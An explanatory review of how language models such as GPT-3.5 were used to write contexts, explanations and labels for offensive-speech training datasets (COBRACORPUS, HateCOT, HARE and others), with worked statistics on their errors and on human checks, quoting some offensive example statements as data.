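# Machine-written contexts and explanations as training data: their errors and the human checks on them

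## Why language models were set to annotate offensive speech

Offensive-speech detection software looks for insults, threats, slurs and demeaning stereotypes in text. Online platforms use it to help their moderators, and social scientists use it to measure hostility across millions of posts. The software is usually a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text, and it needs annotated examples to learn to detect offensive speech. An annotation is a label, a context or an explanation attached to a text. Until about 2022, people usually wrote the annotations. Since then, researchers have often had other language models write them, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, while people check a sample.

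### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

The simplest annotation is a binary label, toxic or not toxic. *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses the remark "your English is very good" to show why this is inadequate. When a white man says it to a non-white colleague, it can be an insult, because it implies that non-white people are not native speakers. When a teacher of English says it to a student, it is a compliment. A dataset that holds only the words and one label will be wrong about one of these cases. More careful labelling won't help, because the right label depends on context (the situation, the speaker and the listener), which the text doesn't include.

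A bare label also leaves out the reason for the judgment. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which contains no rude word, yet most listeners infer from it that women are less qualified. The paper also cites earlier work in which classifiers trained on plain labels came to associate a dialect with toxicity. An explanation is free text that states what a remark implies, whom it targets and why it is or is not offensive. It gives the model more to learn from than a yes-or-no label and gives a moderator reasoning to check.

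People also struggle with the bare question. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked paid raters whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. In a first trial with one overall question, the raters' kappa was 0.175, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. The researchers then asked two separate questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a closely related measure, which is still only moderate. Missing context may well explain part of the remaining disagreement. The comments were replies to videos, but the raters saw only the text, and the researchers acknowledge that some comments make full sense only alongside the video.

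Existing moderation tools do no better on posts that come with context. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared such tools' judgements with those of raters who belonged to the group a post was about. The tools agreed with the raters on 63.6% of posts overall, and on 59.6% of the posts that came with a surrounding conversation.

### Social Bias Frames, made by hand

Sap and colleagues built the main hand-made predecessor of the machine-written datasets. They collected 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites such as Stormfront, and had workers annotate them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers first judged whether a post was offensive, whether its author meant to offend and whether it was lewd. Only those who saw possible offence were then asked whether the post targeted a group. If it did, they named the group and wrote two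 to four stereotypes that the post implied about it. Finally, they judged whether the speaker seemed to belong to that group. Three workers annotated each post, producing about 150,000 annotations, with some 34,000 pairings of a group and an implied stereotype.

The question about the speaker was hard to answer because the workers saw only the post. A slur can be an attack from an outsider but a joke or a reclaimed word from an insider. The workers' chance-corrected agreement on this question was 0.17, against 0.51 on whether the post was offensive. Sap and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to how rare a "yes" was (about 5%), which is reasonable, but the difficulty of guessing about an unseen speaker also matters. Social Bias Frames included explanations but not context. To add context, Zhou and colleagues created COBRACORPUS, a collection of about 33,000 statements with contexts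 and explanations written by GPT-3.5.

### How a model learns from annotations, and how researchers score it

Fine-tuning means taking a model that has already learned from general text and training it further on a narrower set of examples. Sap and colleagues fine-tuned two early OpenAI models, GPT and GPT-2. They joined each post and its annotations into one sequence of N tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusted the model so as to lower this quantity:

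L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₀ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the model's probability for each token, given the tokens before it. The quantity falls as the model gets better at reproducing the annotations. The formula does not measure whether an annotation is right, so a model can score as well by learning to repeat a mistake as by learning to repeat a sound judgement.

That property matters more when a model wrote the annotations. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3.5 (the teacher) to write annotations and trained a version of FLAN-T5, a smaller model (the student), on them.

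To test a student, researchers need a reference label that they treat as correct. They commonly have several people judge the text and use the answer that more than half of them chose. Sap and colleagues converted each answer to 1 or 0, counting "maybe" and "probably" as 1, then averaged the answers and used one half as the cutoff. Two hesitant raters could therefore outvote one who was sure that the post was harmless.

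Three scores compare a model's labels with the reference labels. Suppose 40 of 100 comments have the reference label "offensive". A model flags 50 comments, including 30 of those 40.

- Precision is the share of flagged comments that are offensive by the reference label: 30/50 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of offensive comments that the model flagged: 30/40 = 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

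F1 overstates the performance of a model that flags too much. If the model had flagged all 100 comments, its recall would be 1, its precision 0.40 and its F1 still 0.57. This happens in practice. Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026), in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, tested five models on a reference set in which 44% of the items were positive. The smallest, Gemma-3-1B, had a recall of 0.976 and an F1 of 0.600, but its kappa against the reference labels was 0.011, barely better than chance.

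Sap and colleagues' best model detected offensive posts with a precision of 89.8%, a recall of 70.2% and an F1 of 78.8%, so it was usually right when it flagged a post but missed about three in ten offensive ones. Its explanations were much weaker. For a joke about a teacher who scolds a Black pupil for missing the waste bin with a paper ball, the human annotators had written down stereotypes about Black people and basketball. The model wrote "black people are trash", a generic slur that seems to borrow a word from the post. Better explanations would need a stronger model or better training data, and probably both.

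### What people cost, and what a model costs

Sap and colleagues paid their workers $7 to $12 an hour, which they describe as above the minimum wage, and Zhou and colleagues paid an average of $12.80. Hakimi and colleagues paid $416 for 5,000 comments, or 8.3 cents each. Several raters judged some of the comments, so a single judgement, made up of two yes-or-no answers, cost closer to 5 cents. Writing a sentence about what a remark implies takes longer, and Zhou and colleagues turned to a model because getting explanations from people alone was costly and slow.

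Human annotation also takes more work when relevant examples are rare. In *A comparison of human and ChatGPT classification performance*, Green, Shea and colleagues (2026) studied replies that object to offensive comments. They note that coders may have to read a great many replies to find even a modest number of objections. Sap and colleagues drew on forums where offence was likely because, by an estimate they cite, less than 4% of online content is toxic.

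Reading abuse all day can also harm raters, including by causing acute stress. Sap and colleagues limited how many posts a worker could annotate in a day and referred workers to a crisis line. Zhou and colleagues kept workloads small and offered similar help. Hakimi and colleagues explicitly cite reducing this exposure as a reason to use models. Using models doesn't eliminate the exposure, since six raters in their own study still worked through 5,000 comments, many of them hostile, to provide the test set and a human comparison.

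Zhou and colleagues put the price of a GPT-3.5 explanation at about one cent. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models and their prices, the version they used cost $20 per million tokens, so one cent covered 500 tokens of prompt and answer together. At one cent each, the roughly 32,600 explanations in COBRACORPUS would cost about $330, less than Hakimi and colleagues later paid for yes-or-no judgements on 5,000 comments.

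Prices then fell. A mid-2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. Hakimi and colleagues paid OpenAI $28 to have GPT-5.2 label 25,974 comments, about a tenth of a cent each. They then trained four classifiers, which did about as well when trained on 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels as on 3,800 human ones. Three of the four did better when trained on 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels than on the 3,800 human labels, which had cost $316. The improvement therefore came mostly from the larger number of labels, which the low price made possible.

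### GPT-3.5 and its successors

"GPT-3.5" refers to a family of models. In annotation research, it usually means either text-davinci-003, which Zhou and colleagues used, or gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model that OpenAI released in March 2023 and then updated in dated versions. An error rate measured on one version may not hold for another. OpenAI has now shut down all the versions listed here.

| Model | Shutdown date |
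|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and -0613 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 October 2026 |

endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* also lists 23 October 2026 as the end date for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After a shutdown, OpenAI no longer accepts requests for the model through its standard interface, though some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity. Most researchers therefore cannot rerun the original prompts or generate a second answer from the teacher model to see how stable the first one was. Green and colleagues' 2026 comparison, which scored GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o against human labels on 560 comments, can no longer be repeated in full. The last versions of GPT-4o are due to be shut down on 14 January 2027.

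Researchers in 2026 use newer models as annotators, many with open weights that anyone can download and keep. Hakimi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and also ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on their own hardware. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), a study of models as judges of toxicity, covers GPT-5, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-R1.

Gerard and colleagues used GPT-5 to pick out posts likely to contain one of six kinds of hostile rhetoric. Two trained people labelled a selection without seeing GPT-5's answers. The open-weight Qwen3-14B did best of five candidate models on this test set, and the researchers then used it to annotate 2.86 million posts. Its precision on the test set was 0.70 and its recall 0.93, so three in ten of its flags were wrong by the reference labels. The share is probably higher in the full collection, because hostile posts are rarer there.

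Some teams test models as annotators and then return to human labelling. In *BenCoDiC*, Hoque, Deb Nath and colleagues (2026) tested five AI chatbots on Bengali comments about political news. None met the reliability standard the team had set in advance, so people labelled all 50,250 texts and experts verified their work. The team also avoided invented contexts by keeping each comment with its video caption and the replies around it.

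The GPT-3.5 datasets still matter after the shutdowns because the data and the student models can be used without the teacher model. Zhou and colleagues' student model runs on a single graphics card without access to OpenAI. Later datasets also reuse machine-written text from earlier ones. ToxiGen, a 2022 collection of offensive and harmless statements about minorities, came from GPT-3, a model family that OpenAI retired in January 2024. Zhou and colleagues took their 13,000 starting statements from ToxiGen in 2023, and Suvarna and colleagues took 2,520 in 2025.

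Suvarna and colleagues also kept much of the earlier design. They had GPT-4o invent a preceding comment and a follow-up for each statement, once to make a harmful context and once to make a benign one. Human checkers judged 86% of the contexts to be of high quality, and the team removed the rest, which left 4,302 posts with context. The toxicity labels, however, came from 828 human raters, with six judgements for each post.

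## How the contexts and explanations are generated

The main design choice in these pipelines is how much information to give the model before it writes. In free generation, the prompt contains only the text, and the model generates everything else, including the verdict. In label-guided generation, the prompt also contains an existing label, and the model writes the reasons for it. COBRACORPUS uses free generation at every stage. *HateCOT* (Nghiem and Daumé, 2024) uses label-guided generation to build a training set of 52,137 samples. The two designs produce different kinds of errors, and fluent prose makes both kinds hard to notice.

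### ToxiGen, the starting material

The statements in COBRACORPUS were also written by a model, and come from *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022). Hartvigsen and colleagues wanted a large supply of demeaning statements that contain no slurs or swearwords, and such statements are hard to find by searching the web for keywords. They also wanted an equal number of harmless statements about the same groups, because classifiers trained on scraped posts tend to flag any mention of a minority.

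The researchers chose 13 groups and collected two sets of example sentences for each, one toxic and one benign. The benign examples came from blogs and news articles, and the toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. To enlarge a set, the researchers showed some of its sentences to GPT-3, read the responses and added the best ones. GPT-3 tends to continue a list of similar sentences with another of the same kind. It produced 274,186 statements this way, 98.2% of them free of explicit profanity.

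People never labelled most of these statements. Instead, a statement counts as toxic or benign depending on which kind of examples GPT-3 was shown before writing it. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested this labelling method on 125 prompts. With ordinary sampling, raters agreed with the benign label 95.2% of the time but with the toxic label only 67.7%. The second figure comes from just 62 prompts, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but raters evidently did not consider a sizeable share of the "toxic" statements toxic.

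The mismatch was worse with a second method, ALICE, which Hartvigsen and colleagues designed to produce statements that fool a toxicity classifier. ALICE builds a sentence token by token, keeps the ten best partial sentences at each step, and ranks candidates by a combined score:

score(wᵢ₊₁) = λ_L · log p_LM(wᵢ₊₁ | w₀ … wᵢ) + λ_C · log p_CLF(w₀ … wᵢ₊₁)

Here p_LM is GPT-3's probability for the next token, p_CLF is the classifier's probability for the class opposite to the prompt's, and both weights are 0.5. When the prompt's examples are toxic, the method therefore favours continuations that the classifier scores as benign. The statements often did become milder, and raters confirmed only 40.3% of the toxic labels. ALICE wrote only about 5% of the dataset, so the 67.7% figure better represents the whole dataset.

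### COBRACORPUS: a context and seven fields

All 13,000 ToxiGen statements that Zhou and colleagues used had the tag "offensive". The tag probably came from the prompt, since Hartvigsen and colleagues collected human ratings for only about 10,000 statements, including benign ones. If so, COBRACORPUS includes statements that people would not have called offensive, perhaps as many as a third of the 13,000.

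The researchers first used GPT-3.5 to generate contexts for each statement. They wrote fifty examples by hand, each pairing a statement with a situation, a speaker and a listener. For every new statement, they put five of these examples, chosen at random, in the prompt and sampled three contexts. The same statement can appear with different speakers and listeners. In the handwritten examples, the customer who asks "Excuse me, are any of your bosses here?" is a man speaking to a woman in one case and a white person speaking to a Black person in another.

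These examples strongly influence the output. Of the eleven that Zhou and colleagues print, ten identify the speaker by race, gender or sexuality, and all eleven put the remark in a setting where it would offend. The researchers concede that GPT-3.5 often produced generic identities such as "a white person", with no job or social role, and they warn that such labels encourage the idea that all members of a group are alike. They attribute the generic identities to their focus on the most salient characteristics. The hand-made examples are probably another cause, since GPT-3.5 was imitating them.

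GPT-3.5 then received each statement with one of its contexts and wrote seven explanation fields. The prompt contained three complete examples from a pool of six that the researchers had prepared. One of the six uses the remark about lowering standards to hire more women, which also appears in Social Bias Frames. The table paraphrases that example's entries, which people wrote for GPT-3.5 to imitate.

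| Field | What it records | Entry for the hiring remark |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Where the remark occurs | A hiring conversation at work |
| Speaker | Who makes it | A man |
| Listener | Who hears it | Other coworkers |
| Intent | What the speaker wants to achieve | To avoid underqualified hires, which he fears gender quotas will bring |
| Target group | Whom the remark concerns | Women, and women candidates |
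| Implication | The stereotype behind it | Women candidates can't be as qualified as men, so trying to hire women works against hiring well |
| Power dynamics | Who has the advantage | The man, through gender and because he is on the hiring side |
| Emotional reaction | The target's immediate feelings | Anger at the dismissal of their qualifications, disappointment, a lower sense of worth |
| Cognitive reaction | Lessons and later behaviour | Feeling less welcome, and avoiding jobs with men like the speaker |
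| Offensiveness | Type or degree, in one to three words | Microaggression (a small slight, often unintended) |

The first three rows are the context, and the other seven are the explanation. Their order matters because a language model chooses each word based on the words before it. By the time GPT-3.5 reaches the last field, it has already named a target, a stereotype and hurt feelings, which "harmless" would contradict. The two reaction fields are defined as negative effects, which suits offensive remarks but pushes the model to find offence even in a ToxiGen statement that raters would have judged harmless. Zhou and colleagues suspect the prompts are the cause when GPT-3.5 reads too much into innocent remarks in their separate test set of reversed contexts.

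Zhou and colleagues call a statement with its context and explanation a frame. Three contexts for each of 13,000 statements would have made 39,000 frames, but the finished corpus has 32,582, covering 11,648 different statements. On average, a statement has 14 words, its context 14 and its explanation about 90. A model wrote all of this text apart from the handful of examples in the prompts. People checked only samples of around 500 contexts and 567 explanations, and accepted most of them.

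In one rejected explanation, GPT-3.5 based an implication on a context it had invented. The statement was that there are a lot of "radfems", or radical feminists, in the USA. GPT-3.5 placed it in an online forum about feminism and made the speakers radical feminists. It then wrote that the remark implies that people who don't support radical feminism are wrong. None of the three raters found this likely, and the suggested correction was that the US has many supporters of radical feminism. Raters can reject an implication like this one, but they can't check the context behind it, which can only be plausible or implausible because nobody ever made the remark.

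A more cautious design first has a model mark where context is missing. In *COBIAS*, Govil, Jain and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo on 30 examples to insert blanks into stereotyped statements. Their prompt includes a sentence saying that the poor (or the rich) are ignorant about handling the money they have. The model should put one blank before "money", for the kind of money, and another at the end, for where it came from. Other models then fill the blanks in several ways, and the researchers measure how much a model's response changes. They use the results to judge whether tests of bias are reliable, not to train classifiers. Even this modest task is hard to verify, and a majority of raters accepted the blanks in only 63% of cases.

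### HateCOT: reasons for an existing label

Nghiem and Daumé had no need to invent situations or verdicts. They merged eight existing datasets, including Social Bias Frames and ToxiGen. Each had more than 5,000 samples, published definitions of its labels, and notes on whom a post targets or why it deserves its label. The notes are often fragments such as "targeting people based on race", which are too thin to serve as explanations. The researchers therefore had gpt-3.5-turbo expand them into paragraphs. Their prompt has six parts:

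1. an instruction to elaborate on the annotation and explain, step by step and briefly, why the post should have the given label
2. the dataset's definitions of its labels
3. the post
4. the label
5. the annotation, meaning the human note
6. the opening words of the answer, which already state the label and end in "because"

In the printed example, an angry post mentions targeted harassment, the label is "Not Hate", and a note explains that the post is negative but does not attack protected traits. Because the note already gives the reason, GPT-3.5 only has to finish the sentence. Where a dataset names the target but gives no reason, the instruction is to explain how the post targets that group and how this leads to the label. This variant is closer to free generation because GPT-3.5 must supply the reason itself.

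If several people had annotated a post, Nghiem and Daumé used the majority's label and joined all the notes into one string. If the annotators were narrowly split, the explanation is therefore as confident as it would be for a clear case. People did not choose every label. ToxiGen contributed 7,239 samples, about 14% of HateCOT, and most of ToxiGen's labels record only which examples were in GPT-3's prompt. In some of those samples, GPT-3.5 has presumably explained at length why a statement is toxic when most people would say it isn't.

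Nghiem and Daumé also tested how many explanations per post are useful. They took 1,000 posts from each dataset and had GPT-3.5 write four explanations of each, with enough randomness to vary the wording. They then fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on one, two, three or four explanations per post and tested it on three other datasets. They scored it by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

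| Explanations per post | HateCheck | HateXplain | Latent Hate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.851 | 0.549 | 0.480 | 0.627 |
| Two | 0.879 | 0.534 | 0.516 | 0.643 |
| Three | 0.864 | 0.597 | 0.477 | 0.646 |
| Four | 0.783 | 0.607 | 0.465 | 0.618 |

The researchers settled on three explanations, although three scored only 0.003 higher than two. The score fell with four, mainly because of HateCheck, while the HateXplain score rose slightly. After reading the outputs, the researchers concluded that quality declines as the number of explanations grows. That is odd if GPT-3.5 wrote the four independently, because the fourth should then be as good on average as the first. The student model may instead have done worse because it saw the same posts too often.

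The sample counts for HateCOT's eight datasets are all exact multiples of three, so the 52,137 samples are almost certainly pairs of a post and an explanation, with three explanations for each of about 17,400 posts. HateCOT is still large, but it contains far fewer human judgements than samples.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a 2026 survey, still presents HateCOT as a way to teach reasoning. It calls HateCOT a benchmark for chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it gives a label. But GPT-3.5 wrote HateCOT's explanations to justify labels it had already been given, while a model trained on them learns to write the explanation first and reach a label from it.

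### Free and guided generation on the same posts

In *HARE*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried both designs with gpt-3.5-turbo on Social Bias Frames and on Implicit Hate, a collection of tweets. In the free prompt, they asked the model to explain step by step whether a post is offensive and why. In the guided prompt, they added the target group and the implied stereotype that human annotators had written down, and asked how the post leads to that stereotype. They didn't state the label in the guided prompt, which was hardly necessary because they used it only for posts that people had labelled hateful.

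To filter the explanations, they prompted GPT-3.5 a second time after each one for a verdict, and kept the explanation in the training data only if the verdict matched the human label. Otherwise the student was trained on the label alone. In a separate test on Social Bias Frames, GPT-3.5 was 80.1% accurate when it answered directly and 73.5% accurate when it reasoned first. If it performed similarly on the training posts, the filter removed roughly a quarter of the free explanations.

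The table gives F1 scores for one of the students, Flan-T5-large, which has about 780 million parameters and belongs to the same model family as Zhou and colleagues' student.

| Training data | Social Bias Frames | Implicit Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 82.8 | 72.9 |
| Labels with human-written targets and stereotypes | 83.7 | 73.1 |
| Labels with free explanations | 86.2 | 74.6 |
| Labels with guided explanations | 85.6 | 76.7 |

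Both kinds of machine-written explanation helped more than the short human notes, and neither was clearly better. However, the scores measure the student's labels, not whether its reasons or GPT-3.5's were right.

The filter compares verdicts and ignores reasons, so it can't show whether an explanation is right. One of the training posts is a joke that white people own pets because they can no longer own people. The human annotators wrote that it implies Black people are inferior or should be slaves. GPT-3.5, with the free prompt, wrote that the joke makes light of slavery and spreads a harmful stereotype about white people. Both judged the post offensive, so GPT-3.5's explanation passes the filter even though it names a different group as the one stereotyped. Yang and colleagues present the explanation as evidence that GPT-3.5 is a qualified teacher, because it detected hostility towards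 both groups. A student model trained on it could just as well learn to identify the wrong group as the target.

Guidance doesn't stop models from inventing details either. One HateCOT post complains that many women think they are more attractive than they are, and the human notes amount to an insult and "women are stuck up". GPT-3.5's paragraph adds that the post suggests women only date attractive men, which appears in neither the post nor the notes. In HARE, a student model trained on guided explanations wrote that an abusive joke mentioning a burlap sack from Cuba clearly refers to a past sex-trafficking scandal in the United States. The human annotations mention no such scandal. Nghiem and Daumé did discard explanations that introduced false or irrelevant facts when they found them.

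Still, free and guided generation have different typical risks. In free generation, the model can get the situation, the target and the verdict wrong, but its mistakes at least sometimes show up as disagreement with a human label. The verdict in guided generation is only as accurate as the label it comes from. If the label is wrong, the model is likely to write an explanation that supports it anyway, and nothing in the text will reveal the error.

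### A mental-health case

The best evidence of how readily a model defends a supplied label comes from research on mental health rather than offensive speech. In *MentaLLaMA*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind HARE, wanted to train open models to detect signs of depression, stress or loneliness in social media posts and explain their conclusions. Few written explanations existed because experts are expensive and the posts are sensitive, so the researchers gathered ten labeled datasets and had ChatGPT write about 105,000 explanations.

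Experts prepared the prompt material more thoroughly than in the hate-speech projects. For each dataset they wrote an instruction and 35 example explanations, or 350 explanations in total. Each prompt contained the instruction, two of these explanations for each possible label, the post and its existing label. The answer had to give the label first and then the reasoning.

ChatGPT sometimes disputed the label it was given. It agreed more than 90% of the time on seven of the ten datasets, but less than 70% of the time on T-SID, a set of tweets. The T-SID labels came from an automatic procedure based on groups of Reddit forums, so many may well be wrong. Agreement was also below 80% on loneliness and on interpersonal risk factors, which are more subjective. When ChatGPT objected, experts reviewed the case and corrected the label or the explanation. It is therefore useful for a prompt to leave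 room for objections, but HateCOT's prompt leaves almost none because it includes a ready-made opening.

Yang and colleagues go further and assume that a label is correct when ChatGPT agrees with it. Their own results cast doubt on this. About half of the samples come from SWMH, a Reddit dataset with labels such as anxiety, depression and bipolar disorder, which were also assigned automatically. When the prompt included the label, ChatGPT agreed with it more than 90% of the time. When ChatGPT classified SWMH posts without the label, its F1 was 49.3, or 60.2 with examples in the prompt. Agreement and F1 are different measures, but that can't explain such a wide gap. For a large share of these posts, ChatGPT would have chosen a different label, but it still wrote an explanation supporting the one in the prompt.

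As an automatic check, the team trained a classifier to guess the label from the explanation alone. It scored at least 93.5 in F1 on all ten datasets, so the explanations do support their labels. But the check could not catch wrong labels, because a well-argued explanation of a wrong label would also pass.

The expert examples seem to have helped. On 350 posts, ChatGPT's explanations were closer to the experts' wording when the prompt contained examples than when it didn't. Explanations written with both the examples and the label were also closer than those written with neither. This is weaker evidence for supplying the label, because the experts had written their explanations for that same label, so including it in the prompt made similar wording more likely. The researchers also note that the automatic score they used matches human judgement only moderately well.

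### Pipelines with newer models

The choice between the two designs remains open with newer models. Kalhor, Kamandloo and colleagues (2026), in *From Triage to Impact*, used free generation for 1,200 Persian posts. Gemini 3.5 Flash analysed each post in seven steps: whether it is harmful, whom it targets, which rhetorical tactic it uses, which moral values it invokes, which words support these answers, what story it promotes and how severe it is. Asking for the supporting words improves on COBRACORPUS, because a reader can at least compare the analysis with the post. Two native speakers independently annotated 100 posts. Gemini matched the reference made from their annotations well on most multiple-choice steps and less well on the free text about the post's story and likely impact. Gemini also influenced the selection of posts, because it supplied search keywords and helped decide which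 newly collected posts to keep. Kalhor and colleagues use the dataset to test other models and do not train on it.

Many recent training pipelines are built for guard models, which decide whether a request to a chatbot, or its reply, is safe. *ProGuard* (2025) describes a guard model that handles images as well as text. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote reasoning for 2,000 samples, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on it before training it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. They compared this with reinforcement learning alone and with starting from a model that could already reason. None of the three approaches was best on every measure. The model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's reasoning wrote 114 tokens of reasoning on average, against 52 with reinforcement learning alone, so the machine-written examples made its reasoning longer without clearly improving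 its accuracy.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu address the one-sidedness of guided explanations in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (October 2026). Their teacher model writes out a safe reading of a request and an unsafe one, then compares them. Having to argue both sides should make it harder for the teacher to rationalise a single verdict. A student model learns to store this analysis as a compact set of internal numbers, so it can give a verdict without writing any reasoning and turn the numbers back into text when someone wants an explanation. Processing one request at a time, the student ran 19.4 times as fast as the teacher, and it beat the teacher in most of the tests. But Islam and colleagues assess the recovered text by its similarity to the teacher's reasoning, so a mistake copied from the teacher would score well.

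Some evidence also supports leaving explanations out of training altogether. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier trained on labels alone, matches much larger guard models that write out their reasoning, at about a hundredth of the running cost. The paper offers two possible reasons: current tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, or the task may never have required reasoning. In HARE, explanations improved the student's labels, typically by two to four points, so they can help on subtle hate speech. For plain safety decisions, the main argument for explanations is that a moderator may want to read them, which holds only if they are correct.

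## The errors GPT-3.5 and later models make

Models that annotate offensive speech often flag statements that people consider harmless. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a professor tells a student in class, "Wow! You're so articulate!!" Raters judged this harmless, but GPT-3.5 labeled it offensive. GPT-3.5 also labeled the line "Bounce, shine, and softness are the key to sexy hair" offensive when one woman said it to another as styling advice.

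GPT-3.5's explanation of the first verdict also contains an invented fact. It says the remark implies "that people of color are not typically articulate", but neither the statement nor its context mentions anyone's race. The remark is a familiar slight when a white person makes it to a Black person, and GPT-3.5 probably added those races to the scene. A model trained on this explanation would learn to classify a teacher's praise as a racial insult.

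Models are prone to the same mistake with very short comments. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that gpt-3.5-turbo judged the bare comment "Yes you are." toxic. They also told a GPT model to explain why comments that people had labelled harmless were toxic. For "I hope you have no children in school", it answered that someone was probably trying to belittle another person's parenting or intelligence. For "Can you read?" it gave almost the same answer, with "understanding" in place of parenting. In this case of label-guided generation with a wrong label, the model justified the label by inventing a hostile speaker, and its explanations contained almost nothing specific to the comments.

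GPT-3.5 is also sometimes too lenient. In one COBRACORPUS frame, a white student makes a crude sexual generalisation about Asian mothers to a professor. GPT-3.5 wrote that the speaker intended to make a joke. Only one of three raters found that likely, and the suggested correction was that the speaker meant to insult Asian women.

Other explanations are uninformative rather than wrong. A teacher in a history class says that America is a melting pot, "hence why Chinese are here". According to GPT-3.5, this implies that Chinese immigrants are only here because of a "melting pot" of cultures. This explanation repeats the statement with "only" added and names no stereotype. Such explanations are hard to reject because they contain little that could be false, and two of three raters accepted this one. The suggested correction replaced "melting pot" with "multi-culture", which is hardly more informative.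 Zhou and colleagues note that people tend to explain implications better, while GPT-3.5 sometimes reuses the statement's words.

The generic identities in COBRACORPUS, such as "a white person" or "a Black woman", also cause problems. On average, a speaker description is only three words long and appears in about three frames. In one frame, a white person asks a Black person "What is this going to solve?" during a debate about defunding the police. GPT-3.5 described the power dynamic as racial, and all three raters agreed. The context gives neither person a job, a motive or a relationship to the other, so race is almost the only available explanation for the remark. If the speaker were a city treasurer, the question might be about money.

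Models also mistake counterspeech and reclaimed slurs for abuse. People use counterspeech to object to hateful remarks, often by repeating them, as in "Saying that you hate women shows how misguided you are". A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use for themselves, in affection or defiance. Both involve the same words as hateful posts, so a model that relies heavily on vocabulary will flag them.

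### The counterfactual test

Zhou and colleagues measured how well GPT-3.5 uses context by keeping a statement fixed and changing the setting. They took 1,000 statements from a website where people report microaggressions. Many of these are compliments, criticisms or offers of advice, which can be kind or demeaning depending on the speaker. As with COBRACORPUS, they gave GPT-3.5 handwritten examples, but each example now paired a statement with one harmless and one offensive context. They then had GPT-3.5 write both kinds of context for each of the 1,000 statements. It failed to write a harmless context for 18 of them, which left 982. They call this collection COBRACORPUS-CF, where CF stands for "counterfactual".

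Three raters then judged whether each statement was offensive in each context and chose the context that made it more offensive. To test models, the researchers kept only the statements on which all three raters agreed about both contexts. That left 172 of the 982 statements (17.5%). Each has two contexts, so the test contains 344 statement-context pairs, half offensive and half harmless.

One dissenting rater was enough to exclude a statement, so an exclusion doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-3.5 failed. Still, the raters' kappa was 0.73, which is high for a set that lost more than four-fifths of its statements. Some statements were probably excluded because raters agreed that a context had not changed the meaning. Zhou and colleagues don't separate these exclusions from those caused by disagreement.

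The researchers then had GPT-3.5 explain the 344 pairs, using the same kind of prompt that had produced COBRACORPUS. They recorded a verdict of not offensive if the offensiveness field contained a phrase such as "not offensive", "none" or "harmless", and a verdict of offensive otherwise. GPT-3.5 had a recall of 99.4%, a precision of 52.7% and an accuracy (the share of all verdicts that were correct) of 55.2%.

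A recall of 99.4% on 172 offensive pairs means that GPT-3.5 caught 171 of them. An accuracy of 55.2% on all 344 pairs means that it judged 190 correctly, including 19 of the 172 harmless pairs. It must have flagged the other 153 harmless pairs as offensive.

| | GPT-3.5: offensive | GPT-3.5: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters: offensive | 171 | 1 | 172 |
| Raters: harmless | 153 | 19 | 172 |
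| Total | 324 | 20 | 344 |

The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items that a model flags, was therefore 153/172, or about 89%. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 55.2%, only about five percentage points higher than a program that called everything offensive would get. Its kappa against the raters works out to (0.552 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.10. F1 obscures this poor performance, as it did for the over-flagging model in the earlier example, because flagging everything would score 66.7%, almost as high as GPT-3.5's 68.9%.

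GPT-3.5 had written the harmless contexts itself, on instructions to make the remark harmless, so it could evidently invent an innocent setting. But it largely failed to use that setting when asked to explain the remark. The contexts should have made the task easier, because a model could have beaten chance comfortably using only the people and places they describe. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues wrote by hand, the harmless contexts mostly give people roles, such as an English teacher and a student, while the offensive ones mostly give them a race, gender or sexuality. Of the contexts that raters found more offensive, 27.5% were set at work and 2.9% in a family, compared with 5.8% and 11.4% of the less offensive ones.

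The prompt contributed to the false alarms by including offensive examples and fields for negative reactions, and a plainer question might have produced fewer. The statements may also have misled GPT-3.5, since they all came from a site about microaggressions and it may have seen them discussed that way. The 89% therefore applies to GPT-3.5 with this prompt and these deliberately ambiguous remarks, not to the share of wrong explanations in COBRACORPUS, where most statements probably are offensive. It does mean that the verdicts in COBRACORPUS carry little information about context, because GPT-3.5 would have called nearly any statement offensive whatever the setting. A student model trained on those annotations nevertheless did better on the same pairs, with 66.5% accuracy.

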